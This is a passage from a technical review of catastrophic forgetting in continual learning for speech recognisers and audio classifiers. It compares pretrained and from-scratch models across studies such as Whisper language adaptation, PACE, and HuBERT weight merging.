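| O-LoRA | 53.5 | 87.4 | 69.1 |

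LoRA retained English better than full fine-tuning did, but it forgot Nafsan almost completely because training on Lelepa overwrote the same added matrices. Full fine-tuning retained Nafsan but hardly learned Lelepa, so this result is weak evidence of how much the model would forget if it learned a second language. The team kept the version of each model that did best on Lelepa validation data. With so little speech, full fine-tuning may have begun to overfit after a few steps, in which case the version they kept would have changed too little to forget much Nafsan.

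The team also tried applying LoRA to only the encoder or only the decoder. Changing only the encoder raised English WER to 31.3 per cent, more than any other option. Changing only the decoder raised it to 18.3 per cent but taught the model little Lelepa. *Updating Only Encoders Prevents Catastrophic Forgetting of End-to-End ASR Models* (2022) found nearly the reverse when adapting a recogniser to a new domain. The model forgot little when only its encoder changed and a great deal when only its output layer did, although that layer held just 3.3 per cent of the weights. Moving to a new domain may need only small changes in how the encoder processes sound, while learning Lelepa seems to have needed large ones.

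### Replay with one recording per task

Old recordings of real speakers are often too private to keep for replay. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026), in *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning*, reduced the stored data to a single recording per task. Their method first fine-tunes the model on the new task as usual. It then takes the resulting change in each weight matrix and splits it into simple components, each with a strength $s_i$ and two directions $u_i$ and $v_i$. A gate between 0 and 1 decides how much of each component to keep:

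$$\Delta \hat{W} = \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)\, s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

$\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number $\alpha_i$ into a value between 0 and 1. The method trains only the $\alpha_i$, using the new data and the stored recordings. A recogniser with 46.8 million weights has about 44,000 of them, too few to overfit badly to one recording. All gates start near zero, so the model begins the second stage as it was before the new task.

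The first three of the four experiments used a network trained from scratch on the first task. The fourth used OWSM, an open Whisper-style model with 367 million parameters, pretrained on 180,000 hours of speech in 151 languages. The figures are word error rates (WER) averaged over all tasks at the end of each sequence.

| Sequence | Starting model | Sequential fine-tuning | Replay, 200 recordings | Gates, one recording per task | Separate model for each task |
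|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five English accents | From scratch | 15.1 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| Audiobooks, then new microphones and accents | From scratch | 12.4 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| English, Russian, Dutch, Polish, Swedish | From scratch | 29.3 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| Two collections of spoken Dutch | Pretrained | 18.8 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.2 |

One recording was enough to match or beat replay with 200 recordings in two of the three from-scratch sequences. The exception was the audiobook sequence, where speakers and vocabulary vary less, so a small sample represents the old data better. Most gates ended close to 0 or 1, which means the model kept or discarded most components of the update almost entirely. In the encoder, it discarded more than half of them.

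Weight averaging is a cruder way to keep only part of an update, and it needs no stored data. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme's version, which gives each new task a smaller share of the average, nearly eliminated forgetting on accents but learned the later accents less well. *Continual Learning for End-to-End ASR by Averaging Domain Experts* (2023) fine-tuned separate copies of a pretrained recogniser on different kinds of English and averaged them. The averaged model performed at or near the original model's level on the old test data and within 10 per cent of the best model for each domain. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme later proposed a method without replay in *Parameter-Efficient Continual Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026). It leaves the strongest directions of the pretrained weights unchanged and adapts only the weakest ones.

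### The missing comparison

*Online Continual Learning of End-to-End Speech Recognition Models* (Yang, Lane and Watanabe, 2022) comes closest to comparing pretrained models with models trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on 118 hours of TED talks, then on further talks in ten successive portions, with ten passes over each. They ran the same stream again using input features from HuBERT, a self-supervised speech model.

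Without HuBERT, WER started at 11.0 per cent and fell to 9.8 with training on each new portion alone, 8.6 with a method that also used stored examples, and about 8.1 with retraining on everything. With HuBERT, WER fell faster under all three methods, which ranked in the same order. But the new talks were of the same kind as the old ones, so even fine-tuning on new data alone improved the model. The team tested on one fixed set and didn't measure the loss on earlier portions separately, so the experiment shows that pretrained features speed up learning but doesn't show whether they reduce forgetting.

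The remaining evidence comes from comparing separate studies. *Towards Lifelong Learning of End-to-end ASR* (Chang, Lee and Lee, 2021) is a standard example for recognisers trained from scratch. The network had at least about ten million weights and was trained on three English collections in turn: read newspaper text, audiobooks and telephone conversations. After fine-tuning on all three, its word error rate on the newspaper text had risen from 14.2 to 25.1 per cent. On audiobooks it was 38.8 per cent, against 13.7 per cent for a network trained only on them. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) didn't help, but 30 minutes of stored speech reduced the audiobook figure to about 28 per cent.

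The next table compares such results with those for pretrained recognisers. Each row shows WER on old material before and after fine-tuning without any method to reduce forgetting.

| Study | Starting model | New training | Old material | WER before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vander Eeckt and Van hamme | From scratch | Four English accents | US English | 15.4 → 18.2 |
| Chang and colleagues | From scratch | Audiobooks, phone calls | Newspaper text | 14.2 → 25.1 |
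| Vander Eeckt and Van hamme | From scratch | Four languages | US English | 15.4 → 44.6 |
| Qian and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Irish | English | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Whisper-small | Lelepa | English | 15.7 → 26.2 |
| Vander Eeckt and Van hamme | OWSM small | Two Dutch collections | English | 13.4 → 24.3 |
| Kwok and colleagues | Whisper-small | Esperanto | English | 14.6 → 69.0 |
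| Della Libera and colleagues | Whisper large-v2 | Kinyarwanda | Ten languages | 11.6 → about 149 |

The largest losses are in pretrained models, but this doesn't show that pretraining makes forgetting worse, because the experiments differ in other ways. The pretrained recognisers mostly learned an unfamiliar language, while two of the three from-scratch networks stayed within English. The third had a separate output layer for each language, which later languages couldn't overwrite. Learning rates and amounts of training also differ, and such choices can matter a lot even within one family of models, as the two Whisper results at the extremes show. Finally, the old material for a from-scratch network is the first task in the sequence, sometimes learned from hundreds of thousands of examples, while for Whisper it is a small part of what the model learned in pretraining.

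Word error rate (WER) distorts the comparison. A model that outputs long passages of nonsense can score far above 100 per cent, although it has forgotten no more than a model that outputs nothing and scores exactly 100 per cent.

Della Libera and colleagues state in their introduction that models trained from scratch have unstable features and that large pretrained models offer more robust ones. They cite work by Ostapenko and colleagues on vision and text for this claim. They also mention an earlier study in which Li and colleagues added languages to recognisers trained only from scratch. Neither their own experiments nor Li's include both pretrained models and models trained from scratch.

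A recogniser trained from scratch needs a lot of transcribed speech before it has anything to forget, which makes the comparison difficult in practice. In *Measuring the Impact of Individual Domain Factors in Self-Supervised Pre-Training* (2022), a wav2vec 2.0 network with random weights had a word error rate of about 98 per cent on audiobooks, while the pretrained version had 13.5 per cent on clean recordings and 19.3 per cent on harder ones. A continual-learning sequence that started with such a poorly trained network would have the same problem as the 3-billion-parameter language model that never learned its tasks.

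Mehta and colleagues solved this for text by giving the pretrained and from-scratch models enough data to reach similar accuracy, and the same should be possible for speech. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme's from-scratch network reached a word error rate of 6.4 per cent on audiobooks after about 104,000 recordings, then lost 10.6 points when it learned new microphones and accents. Repeating that sequence with a pretrained encoder in the same network, and stopping training on the first task at 6.4 per cent, would give the first direct answer for speech.

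## Speech and audio models on tasks other than transcription

Research on models that recognise emotions, speakers, keywords and everyday sounds has the same gap as research on speech recognisers. A short search found no study that trains the same audio network on a sequence of such tasks from both pretrained and random weights. Researchers have studied pretrained and randomly initialised models separately, and most recent work uses pretrained ones.

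### Six audio benchmarks

*PACE* (Li, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested continual learning methods on EAT, a 12-layer audio transformer. During self-supervised pretraining on about 5,000 hours of YouTube clips, EAT had learned to fill in hidden parts of spectrograms, which are plots of a sound's energy at each pitch over time.

The team split six datasets into sequences of new classes in the class-incremental setting. Three require broad distinctions, one between environmental sounds, one between city sounds and one between spoken words. The other three require finer distinctions. In two of these, the model must identify 630 speakers, who arrive two or three at a time, and in the third it must identify 16 singing techniques, such as vibrato. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four of the six datasets.

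| Method | 50 environmental sounds | 35 spoken words | 630 speakers, two at a time | 16 singing techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen EAT, output layer trained in sequence | 40.5 | 32.8 | 2.3 | 13.8 |
| LoRA and output layer trained in sequence | 64.0 | 30.6 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| L2P (prompts) | 39.5 | 14.7 | 1.5 | 20.4 |
| Frozen EAT, nearest class mean | 33.3 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 32.9 |
| RanPAC, fully frozen | 92.5 | 81.2 | 75.9 | 61.5 |
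| RanPAC, adapted on first task | 92.3 | 90.5 | 85.6 | 62.8 |
| PACE | 95.8 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 69.1 |
| Joint training | 96.5 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 76.7 |

RanPAC, which classifies with running statistics of the features, beat every method that kept training prompts or other small modules. The best of these trained methods reached 88.8 per cent on environmental sounds but only 47.8 per cent on speakers and 49.7 per cent on singing. Li and colleagues found that prompt methods such as L2P lost nearly three times as much accuracy on audio as on images.

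According to the paper, tuning small modules teaches EAT the first task well, but each later task then shifts the features so much that the model forgets. The scores in the table can't establish this, because they also include damage to the output layer. With frozen features, an output layer trained on the tasks in sequence scored 40.5 per cent on environmental sounds, while RanPAC scored 92.5 on the same features, so more than 50 points were lost without any feature shift. Training LoRA modules along with the output layer raised the score from 40.5 to 64.0.

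A better test used a statistical classifier and let the features change over several tasks. When the model learned to classify singing techniques, its accuracy on the first two fell from 100 per cent to 7.9 per cent by the eighth task, because the stored statistics no longer matched the features it produced. Some of the fall must come from choosing among 16 techniques instead of two, but joint training on the same 16 reached 76.7 per cent.

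### Limiting the shift

The team's own method, also called PACE, lets the features change for a limited time:

1. On the first task, it trains the output layer briefly and fixes it, then trains LoRA modules in the later layers only. It then replaces the output layer with a statistical classifier.
2. For a few more tasks, it adds a new LoRA module each time and restricts the updates to directions that should hardly affect earlier features.
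3. It then freezes the network and updates only the classifier's statistics.

The second step relies on the orthogonality that Ramasesh and colleagues used to explain low forgetting. An update orthogonal to a layer's old inputs doesn't change the layer's response to them. On singing techniques, restricting updates in this way reduced forgetting during the adaptation phase from 57.9 points to 23.7. Forgetting was 27.6 points when only the first task could change the features, so restricted updates over several tasks caused no more forgetting than changing them on the first task alone.

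The best point to stop adapting the model varied widely between datasets. With restricted updates, adapting on three tasks instead of one reduced accuracy on city sounds from 97.1 to 81.4 per cent. On speaker data, adapting on 15 tasks instead of one raised accuracy from 85.6 to 90.4 per cent. Each speaker task had only two speakers, so the model learned little from the first one about how voices differ.

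### Pretraining objectives and class labels

Li and colleagues attribute the shifts to a mismatch between pretraining and the later tasks. Filling in a spectrogram trains a model to learn detailed patterns of pitch and time, but not to group sounds by meaning. The model must then reshape its features for each task, and the shift can be larger than the small differences between two speakers or two ways of singing. The gap between RanPAC and joint training is 13.8 points for singing and only 1 point for city sounds, which fits this explanation.

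They tested the account with only two models, EAT and a similar model called SSLAM, both pretrained without labels. Mulimani and Mesaros (2025) partly fill this gap in *Online incremental learning for audio classification using a pretrained audio model*, which uses the same 50 environmental sounds with CNN14, a convolutional network pretrained to label the sounds in YouTube clips. They kept CNN14 frozen and applied RanPAC's classifier without adapting the network on the first task.

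Classifying by class means scored 88.5 per cent with CNN14's features and 33.3 with EAT's. With the RanPAC classifier, the two networks scored almost the same, at 93.4 and 92.5. EAT's features therefore contained the information needed to tell the sounds apart, but not in a form that worked well with class means. This is evidence that the pretraining objective matters, although the networks, the number of tasks and the distance measures also differed. CNN14 had also trained on labels for many similar sounds, which may explain part of its advantage.

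Even with its pretrained weights frozen, CNN14 forgot earlier tasks unless the classifier was protected too. Mulimani and Mesaros found that an ordinary output layer trained on one task after another forgot 67.9 points, while the RanPAC classifier forgot 2.5. In a domain-incremental test, the model identified ten kinds of place, such as airports and parks, from recordings made in nine cities. The RanPAC classifier scored 61.4 per cent and forgot 2.0 points, while an output layer trained on all the cities together scored 60.3 per cent. Like the results for frozen image models, these don't show how much pretrained weights forget when they are trained further.

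### A sound classifier trained from scratch

Mulimani and Mesaros note that most work on continual audio classification trains a network from scratch on the first task. In a recent example, *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification*, Casciotti and Mesaros (2026) trained a convolutional network of the same family as CNN14 from random weights. On each of two datasets, AudioSet and FSD50K, the network learned the 50 largest classes, 30 in the first task and five in each of four later tasks.

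The metric is mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks correct labels above wrong ones, because a clip can contain several sounds at once. The table shows the average change on earlier tasks and the shortfall on new tasks compared with a jointly trained network, both in points. The classes were in random order.

| Method | AudioSet: change on earlier tasks | AudioSet: shortfall on new tasks | FSD50K: change on earlier tasks | FSD50K: shortfall on new tasks |
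|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze all features after task 1 | −0.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 7.9 |
| Penalise changes in old outputs | −3.5 | 6.9 | −6.8 | 13.4 |
| Protect the top 12.5% of filters | −17.2 | 24.7 | −21.8 | 31.7 |
| Protect all filters | −13.8 | 19.7 | −13.3 | 21.6 |

Freezing the features and training only the output layer almost eliminated forgetting, although Casciotti and Mesaros conclude that forgetting happens mainly in the deeper layers, particularly the output layer. The design largely guarantees this near-absence of forgetting. Each class has its own output, and the loss covers only the classes in the current task, so nothing that affects an old class should change once the features are frozen. The forgetting in the other rows must involve features that changed and no longer matched the old outputs.

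Even the network with all its filters protected lost more than 13 points. This may be because its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations using statistics of recent data, kept adapting and shifted its features. The fully frozen network kept these layers fixed.

These results qualify the view that freezing works only for pretrained models. After a first task with 30 classes, a network trained from scratch had features good enough to learn 20 more with a modest loss. A large first task can act as a small pretraining stage, as it also did in the image experiments of *The Importance of Being Lazy*. However, the later classes came from the same dataset, and the network would probably do worse on less similar sounds. The experiment also didn't test a pretrained network on the same sequence, so it can't show how much pretraining would have reduced the loss. Pretrained networks of this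 family are public, so this comparison would be easy to add, but the clips or labels used in pretraining must not overlap with the test classes.

### Six speech tasks in one decoder

*Continual Speech Learning with Fused Speech Features* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained Whisper-base on six speech tasks in sequence: spotting keywords, identifying ten speakers, recognising four emotions, identifying what a speaker wanted done, marking details such as cities in a transcript (slot filling), and transcribing audiobooks. The model wrote every answer as text after a tag naming the task. The encoder stayed frozen, so all forgetting happened in the decoder, as in the benchmark that taught large Whisper models ten new languages.

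Earlier research found that a speech encoder's upper layers mostly encode the words, while its lower and middle layers retain more information about the speaker and tone of voice. Whisper's decoder normally receives only the top layer. The team therefore added a small fusion layer that learns a different mixture of encoder layers for each task, and combined it with replay of up to 1,000 stored examples. The table gives scores in per cent after the last task.

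| Task | Sequential fine-tuning | Replay | Replay and layer fusion | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 81.8 | 96.8 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Speakers | 16.1 | 67.9 | 82.1 | 58.9 |
| Emotions | 52.4 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 63.3 |
| Intentions | 33.7 | 91.0 | 95.4 | 99.6 |
| Slot filling | 0.0 | 81.7 | 79.6 | 78.4 |

Without replay, slot filling fell from 75.1 to zero. The last task was plain transcription, so the model may simply have stopped adding slot markers. Replay prevented most of the forgetting on every task. Layer fusion mainly improved speaker accuracy, from 67.9% to 82.1%. The test set probably had only 56 recordings, because all four speaker accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/56 after rounding. The improvement would then be eight more recordings classified correctly.

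A second version of the method did better on keywords (95.3 per cent) and intentions (98.7 per cent). It first ran through the whole sequence to learn the layer mixtures, then trained a new model with those mixtures fixed. The new model therefore began with information about all the later tasks, which a continual learner wouldn't have.

The form of the answer also affected the scores. In a test of prompts, the model identified intentions correctly 75.7 per cent of the time when it wrote only the label, and 99.3 per cent when it first wrote a few words introducing the label. A generative speech model's low score can therefore come partly from difficulty in producing the expected kind of output rather than a lack of ability.

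### How one task changes a speech encoder

*Speech-FT* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how fine-tuning damages the features of HuBERT, a self-supervised speech encoder with 94 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned HuBERT on one task, discarded the output layer, froze the encoder and trained new small classifiers on several tasks. Any drop in performance on this test comes from the encoder's features.

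They also tried a simple repair, which averages the weights before and after fine-tuning:

$$\hat\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta'$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model, $\theta'$ is the fine-tuned one, and $\alpha$ was 0.25, so the pretrained weights count for three quarters of the merged model. The phone error rate in the table is like word error rate, but it counts mistakes in individual speech sounds. All figures are percentages.

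| Fine-tuning | Phone error rate | Speaker accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 81.9 | 65.0 |
| Speakers | 29.1 | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Speakers, with LoRA | 13.1 | 87.3 | 62.8 |
| Speakers, then merged | 6.9 | 88.8 | 66.0 |
| Transcribing audiobooks | 5.4 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
| Transcribing TED talks | 5.2 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Phones, then speakers | 25.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Phones, then speakers, merged after each | 4.8 | 87.6 | 65.8 |
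| Phones and speakers together | 2.9 | 86.6 | 57.1 |

Training the encoder to identify speakers made it much worse at distinguishing speech sounds. Training it on transcription could make it worse at distinguishing speakers, although training on TED talks did little harm. LoRA reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, even though the original weights stayed fixed. Merging removed most of the damage, and the merged model identified speakers slightly better than the fully fine-tuned one.

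Training the encoder on phones and then on speakers is a small continual learning experiment. Its phone error rate was 2.2 per cent after training on phones alone and rose to 25.7 per cent after training on speakers. The forgetting was in the features themselves, because a new classifier could not restore performance on phones. In the image experiments, by contrast, refitting the classifier recovered a substantial part of what the models had lost. The pretrained encoder was not compared with one trained from scratch, so pretraining may still have reduced the forgetting.

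The merged encoder's weights moved further from their original values than the weights of an encoder trained with a penalty on weight changes, but its features stayed closer to the original features. The distance that weights move is therefore a poor guide to forgetting on its own. Peng and colleagues also found this when they measured the directions in which image models' weights move.

Continued self-supervised training also caused some forgetting. Lin and colleagues trained HuBERT further on Mandarin, then tested it on English tasks using a combined score, where 0 corresponds to simple sound features and 1,000 to the best published results. The score fell from 870 to 790. Merging restored it to 867 but lost about half of the improvement in Mandarin transcription. Cossu and colleagues found that text models forgot much less during continued pretraining, but those models trained on new subjects,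 not a new language.

Retaining pretrained abilities can also help a model learn the new task. Zaiem, Parcollet and Essid (*Less Forgetting for Better Generalization*, 2024) fine-tuned two self-supervised encoders for transcription on 10 hours of English or 50 hours of Danish. LoRA, EWC and replay of the pretraining task usually produced fewer errors than plain fine-tuning, especially on recordings unlike the training data. The largest gain was on Danish recordings by volunteers, where replay reduced the word error rate from 30.4 to 23.6 per cent. The replayed recordings were English audiobooks, so the benefit didn't depend on replaying Danish speech.

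To check whether forgetting explained the gains, Zaiem and colleagues measured how well one of the fine-tuned encoders could still do its pretraining task. Its loss on that task was six or seven times higher after the best ordinary method than after LoRA or EWC, and twice as high as after replay. The ordinary method also led to more transcription errors, so less forgetting went with better transcription overall, but it didn't predict which of the other three methods would do best. Replay had the lowest average error on English, at 24.3 per cent against 24.8 for LoRA, even though the loss on the pretraining task was about three times higher after replay than after LoRA.

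Freezing the encoders completely raised average word error on English from 26.1 to 33.4 per cent for the smaller encoder, and the larger one could not learn to transcribe. Frozen features were enough for recognising environmental sounds, but transcription with a simple output layer required updating the encoders.

### Text models that learn to listen and speak

Developers often build a spoken assistant by teaching a pretrained language model to handle speech. *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured what such a model forgets in the process. The researchers took the text part of an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and added 10,000 new tokens that represent short pieces of speech. The model learned first to transcribe speech, then to read text aloud, and finally to answer spoken questions.

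The model lost much of its original ability with text. Its accuracy fell from 70.0 to 14.3 per cent on a set of general questions asked in text and from 78.9 to 6.0 per cent on a set of trivia questions, and the share of written instructions it followed fell from 77.1 to 20.1 per cent. Most of the loss came while the model learned to read aloud, when it had to alternate between producing text and speech tokens.

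Replay prevented most of the loss of knowledge and, as with T0, needed only a small amount of old data. The training data at each stage included examples from every earlier stage and text instructions resembling the model's original training, with each source amounting to half a per cent of the new dataset. After the final stage, the model trained with replay answered 66.3 per cent of the general questions correctly and followed 57.9 per cent of instructions. Replay also helped with the new skill, raising accuracy on the same questions from 7.3 to 50.3 per cent when they were spoken and the model answered in text.

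Merging the weights from different stages hardly helped, raising accuracy on the general questions to at most 19.3 per cent. This is compatible with the HuBERT result, because the HuBERT merge gave the original weights a 75 per cent share, while Hsiao and colleagues gave them at most a few per cent and the final model 90 per cent. A larger share for the original might have preserved more text ability, but would probably have weakened the new speech skills.

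### Is speech harder to protect than images or text?

The position paper *Rethinking Continual Learning for Speech and Audio* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that findings from vision and text may not carry over to speech. It reports no experiments.

They argue that images consist of pixels and text of words or word pieces, but speech is a continuous wave in which the model itself must find the sounds, words and changes of speaker. The features it learns represent the words, the speaker's identity, emotion, accent and recording conditions in one shared space, so training for one of these disturbs the others. For example, adapting a model to recognise emotion might blur the differences between speech sounds that transcription relies on. They argue that penalising changes to important weights wouldn't prevent this, because even small changes can distort the whole space. Training only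 small added modules wouldn't either, because the modules still alter the shared features. They conclude that continual learning for speech should aim to preserve the structure of those features, and that accuracy on old tests may not reveal damage to that structure.

Fine-tuning HuBERT on a speaker task raised its phone error rate more than fivefold, and fine-tuning with LoRA still more than doubled it. The increase after fine-tuning on emotion depended on the dataset. The rate rose from 5.2 to 16.1 per cent with one dataset, but only to 6.6 per cent with another.

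An encoder trained on phones and speakers together did well on both, so one set of features can serve the two tasks. Its emotion accuracy fell, which suggests that the model loses information its current training doesn't reward. Merging reversed most of the loss without any old data. The fusion study relied on different layers holding different kinds of information, but its speaker test was small and is weak evidence. A LoRA module can be switched off when it isn't needed, which is how Whisper kept its English after learning Irish.

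None of these studies shows that speech is special in this respect. Image features also mix an object's identity with its pose, lighting, background and style, and text features mix topic, grammar, sentiment and writing style. Models of both kinds lose abilities that new training doesn't use. When Cossu and colleagues trained a ResNet further, a new classifier on its features didn't restore the lost abilities. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work on image models in which fine-tuning distorted pretrained features and averaging weights made the models more robust.

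The most direct evidence for a difference between audio and images is Li and colleagues' comparison of methods on audio and image benchmarks, which Xiao and colleagues cite for their claim about audio encoders. However, the audio model in that comparison was pretrained without labels, and the results with CNN14 suggest that the kind of pretraining matters a lot. Some of the gap may therefore come from self-supervised pretraining and not from sound itself. Similarly, in image models, replay on CIFAR-100 worked much better from a network pretrained on labels than from one pretrained with SimCLR.

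A fair comparison of image and speech encoders would pretrain both with the same self-supervised method, then fine-tune each to recognise one attribute, such as lighting for images or speaker identity for speech, until both had improved by a similar amount. New classifiers trained on the frozen features would then measure how much each encoder had lost on the other attributes. Even a clear difference would mainly show how much the encoders forget from pretraining, not how much they forget from earlier tasks in a sequence.
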